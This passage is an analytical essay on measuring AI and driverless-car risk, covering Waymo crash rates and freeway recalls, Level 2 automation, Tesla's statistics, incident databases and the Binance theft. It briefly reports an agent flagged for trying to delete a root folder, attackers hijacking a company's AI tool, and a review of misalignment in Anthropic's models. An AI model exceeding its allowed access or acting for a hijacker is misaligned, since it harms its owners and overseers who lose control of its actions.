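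Rear-end collisions fell least, with a rate 48% below the human one, compared with 96% for collisions at intersections. They make up about half of Waymo's remaining injury crashes. Usually the other driver runs into the driverless car. Among the more serious rear-end crashes in Jang's data, which cover several companies, other vehicles hit driverless cars about eight times as often as the reverse. Abrupt braking could cause such collisions, though Jang found no sign of this.

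Fatal crashes are too rare to compare Waymo with human drivers yet. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the American rate at 1.1 to 1.4 fatal crashes per 100 million miles since 2014, so human drivers might have had three or four fatal crashes over the distance Waymo has driven. One crash more or less would change the comparison a great deal.

### Freeway closures without a crash

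Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways because its cars have driven few miles on them. The company stopped freeway rides in May 2026 after its cars had entered construction zones. According to a recall report published by NHTSA (2026), the American road safety regulator, Waymo began a software update on June 16 and began returning to freeways on June 25.

The update didn't solve the problem. Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, reports that three cars entered an active construction closure on November 5, and that another tried to get around police cars holding back traffic. California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways on November 11, and the company then paused freeway rides nationwide. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts eleven closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 9. One recall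 covered these incidents, and the other covered cars that didn't stay stopped for police hand signals. As of November 30, Waymo had no fix for the closed-lane problem, so it was keeping its cars off freeways.

None of the eleven incidents caused a collision or an injury, so they would not raise an injury rate even if the comparison included freeways. But a car that drives into a lane where people are working could kill several of them, so estimates of expected harm should account for these incursions.

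Waymo responded by reducing its cars' exposure to the danger. It had done the same in the spring, when it used map changes and weather controls to keep the cars away from flooded, higher-speed roads, according to another NHTSA recall report. The cars stayed at Level 4 throughout, but their risk changed with where Waymo let them drive.

Sataua also quotes Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, as warning that Waymo's software keeps changing, so data from old miles may not show how today's cars perform. About four-fifths of the miles date from 2025 or later, which reduces this concern. The concern is greater for freeways, a new kind of road to which Waymo is still adapting its software.

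### A lower rate and a larger total

At Waymo's crash rate, a fleet would have to drive 3.77 / 0.67 ≈ 5.6 times as far as human drivers to have as many injury crashes. Overall mileage would therefore have to grow by about 460% to cancel the reduction in the crash rate. Waymo's website incorrectly puts this break-even point at an increase of just over 80%, which is the size of the reduction in the crash rate.

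Whether total crashes on the road rise or fall depends on how many of the fleet's miles replace human driving. If the fleet drives $W$ million miles and people drive $D$ million fewer as a result, the change in injury crashes is about

$$0.67W - 3.77D.$$

The total falls if $D$ is more than about 18% of $W$. Suppose the fleet drives 100 million miles and has 67 injury crashes. If people drive 50 million fewer miles as a result, they have about 189 fewer injury crashes, and the total falls by about 122. If they drive only 10 million fewer, they have about 38 fewer crashes, and the total rises by about 29, even though the driverless cars are much safer per mile. Driverless taxis also travel empty between passengers, which adds miles without replacing anyone's trip.

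### Are the middle levels the most dangerous?

At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but a person must watch the road and take over when needed. Many people think this is riskier than either driving oneself or letting the car do everything. They reason that drivers pay less attention when a better system gives them less to do. Some invented numbers show how the risk could rise and then fall as the system improves.

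| System | Miles between failures | Failures the driver misses | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Basic assistance | 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 |
| Better assistance | 10,000 | 1 in 50 | 2 |
| Driverless | 10 million | All, as there is no driver | 0.1 |

The better assistance system fails a tenth as often as the basic one, but its driver is twenty times as likely to miss each failure, so crashes double. Handovers also take time, and Schwarz cites data suggesting that drivers may need around 15 seconds to regain control from a highly automated car and up to 40 seconds to stabilise it fully. At 65 miles an hour, a car covers more than a quarter of a mile in 15 seconds.

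The mechanism is plausible, but crash records don't confirm that it makes partial automation more dangerous overall. IIHS (2024) compared crash rates for Nissan Rogues with different equipment. Emergency braking intervenes only briefly, so adding it leaves a car at Level 0.

| Equipment | Driving level | Front-to-rear crash rate (no features = 100) |
|---|---:|---:|
| No crash-avoidance features | 0 | 100 |
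| Collision warning and emergency braking | 0 | 51 |
| The same, with adaptive cruise control | 1 | 46 |
| Partial automation | 2 | 38 |

Although risk appears to fall with each level, IIHS concluded that there was little evidence of partial automation preventing crashes. It didn't find that the systems caused more crashes either. The apparent benefit of partial automation was the same on slow roads, where drivers would rarely switch it on. Cars with the system were also more likely to have good headlights, and the differences in crash rates were greatest in the dark. These were older cars, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the automation was on at the time of a crash.

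Tesla reports crashes separately for driving with Autopilot, its Level 2 system, turned on. *A note on Tesla's revised safety report crash rates* (Goodall, 2024) shows how much Autopilot's apparent advantage depends on the driving it is compared with. For early 2021, Tesla first reported 23.9 crashes per 100 million miles with Autopilot, and 48.8 without Autopilot but with features such as emergency braking. In January 2023, it revised the Autopilot figure for the same period to 21.6 and gave a single figure of 101.6 for all other driving. The revision increased Autopilot's apparent advantage from a factor of two to almost five.

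The revised figure would make sense if Tesla drivers had nearly always switched off their safety features. That is very unlikely, because emergency braking turns on by default at the start of every drive. Goodall couldn't explain the figure. At the time, drivers also used Autopilot almost entirely on freeways, which have fewer crashes per mile.

Tesla has since claimed that its newer supervised system is ten times safer than human drivers, and senators have asked for proof, according to Carscoops' *Tesla Says FSD Is 10 Times Safer Than Humans, Senators Want Proof* (2026). *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) points out that carmakers generally compare their systems with average human driving instead of with similar drivers in similar cars. It also recommends judging the driver and the system together, since both determine whether the car crashes.

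The handover problem should be worst at Level 3, because drivers may stop watching the road but must still take over when alerted. IIHS describes Level 3 cars as very rare, so there is almost no record to examine. There is no record for Level 5 because no such cars exist.

Risk can also differ more between systems at the same level of automation than between levels. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) found that in San Francisco, automated test cars with a safety driver crashed about as often as human drivers. Waymo's driverless cars crashed less often, and Cruise's crashed significantly more often. Both companies' driverless cars are Level 4, so a curve with one point for that level would hide the difference between them.

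The hypothesis that middle levels of automation are the riskiest remains reasonable, but the records fit at least as well with risk staying flat at partial automation and then falling at Level 4. That fall may be due as much to how Waymo operates as to the level of automation, because Waymo maintains its own fleet and chooses its roads, and differs from a private owner in many other ways.

### What incident databases count

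Most other AI systems have no equivalent of miles driven. Researchers often use public databases of AI incidents, which rely heavily on press reports. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* cites 233 incidents from the AI Incident Database for 2024, 56% more than in 2023. Growth in use, wider press attention or more diligent reporting by volunteers could each produce such an increase even if no system became more dangerous.

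Crash reports show how far a count and a rate can diverge. NHTSA has collected reports on automated cars since mid-2021. Jang removed duplicates and irrelevant reports, leaving 828 incidents through 2024 (about 20 a month) and 1,622 from January 2025 to August 2026 (about 80 a month). Over roughly the same periods, Waymo's driverless mileage rose from about 1 million a month to 12 million, so the incidents grew much more slowly than Waymo's driving. Dividing incidents by miles wouldn't give a proper rate, because the incidents include other companies and supervised cars, and a 2025 rule change excluded some minor damage.

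Crash counts are a poor way to compare the risk of different levels of automation. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* cites more than 2,400 reported crashes for cars with driver assistance (Level 2) between July 2021 and November 2023, and nearly 340 for automated driving systems (Levels 3 to 5). But far more people drive cars with driver assistance, and Goodall notes that companies had to report only severe crashes at Level 2, compared with all known crashes at Levels 3 to 5. They didn't have to report mileage at any level.

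Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla's record month* that Tesla's driver-assistance crashes reached a record 236 in July 2026, four of them fatal. This count also lacks a mileage figure. Lambert adds that the public had never connected the four fatal crashes with Tesla's software, so a database built from news stories would probably have missed them. Official records have gaps too, and Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, question how much the public can learn from federal files that are so heavily redacted.

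Even a known crash can be hard to assign to an automation level. In one fatal Tesla crash, investigators confirmed that the driver had overridden the system (Campbell, 2026, *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*). That crash could reasonably be classified as either Level 2 or manual driving, and a database that records only one of these will mislead some users.

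The wording of reports creates another bias. Jang used a language model to identify which vehicle had struck the other, based on crash descriptions written by the companies. In 26 cases, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car was the striking vehicle, but the model identified it as such in only seven. Jang thinks the model followed the companies' framing. People who sort incidents using company statements could easily make the same mistake.

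Databases also differ on what counts as an incident. The Machine Record, an online catalogue of cases, includes *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*, although no collision or injury had occurred in the closed lanes. The entry repeats a press figure of 3,871 recalled vehicles, while Rivers gives 4,488. It also describes the three cars near Burlingame as entering construction zones on separate occasions, whereas Sataua describes one closure on one day, so a database could count one incident or three.

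Estimating risk per level would require a database to record each system's level at the time of the harm and the amount of use at every level, including uses that caused no harm. Without the usage figures, a high incident count at one level could mean only that most people use systems at that level. Incident reports are still useful for learning how harm happens, and a single well-documented case can reveal a route to harm that nobody had modelled.

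### Access and the Binance theft

In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blamed the North Korean group TraderTraitor (The Record, *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*, 2026). According to Futurism's account of Binance's investigation, the attackers prepared for months, used sham job interviews and hijacked one of Binance's own AI tools. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026), the security executive Ori Segal argued that only the hijacking of the AI tool was new and that the other steps needed no AI.

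On Segal's account, the attackers took control of a model that the victim had already let into its systems, so they didn't depend on having one that was unusually good at hacking. A hijacked model can use whatever access its owner has given it. The same model could be almost harmless if it could only read public prices and ruinous if it could change internal systems, yet its ratings for reasoning and generality would be identical. This makes the Cloud Security Alliance's decision to give permission its own axis look sensible.

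We can't tell from one theft how often access matters more than capability, and attackers this patient might have found another way in. Capability can also add to risk indirectly, since companies are likely to give wider access to a tool that does more useful work.

Developers who build agents also link capability to risk. Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 developers at IBM for *The Perils of Agency*. Ten worried that connecting agents to tools and data exposed those resources to attack or damage. Security staff had flagged one agent for "trying to find and delete root folder". The developers' controls often limited what an agent could reach or do without approval, which also made it less useful. The developers had few reliable ways to check whether these controls worked. The interviews indicate where developers see danger, but they don't measure how often harm occurs.

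### Slow deployment and rare catastrophes

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume that this would lead to superintelligence. They want institutional reform, and they consider society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks.

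Waymo's history partly supports them. The project began in 2009, opened a driverless service to the public in 2020 and started carrying passengers on California freeways in November 2025. A year later a regulator took the cars off those freeways, and the fleet still had fewer than 5,000 vehicles. But Waymo spent much of that time making the cars good enough, so capability also limited the pace. Other uses of AI face weaker constraints. A criminal who downloads a model doesn't need a permit, and a developer can use a new model internally before releasing it to customers.

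A more serious objection is that rare catastrophes leave no record until they happen. If the chance of an AI catastrophe were 10% a year, there would be about a two-in-three chance of four years passing without one ($0.9^4 \approx 0.66$). Even if the annual chance were 50%, four years would pass without one about 6% of the time. A longer record would help if the systems stayed the same, just as more miles will eventually help in estimating Waymo's fatality rate. But AI models change, and the early years of the record cover systems that could do much less than their successors.

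The absence of a catastrophe could also have more than one explanation. Slow adoption and human checks may have prevented one, as Kapoor and colleagues' view suggests, or the models may not yet have been able to cause one. METR's review of misalignment in Anthropic's models pointed mainly to limited capability. If that is the reason, the lack of a catastrophe so far is weak evidence about the risk from the next, more capable model.
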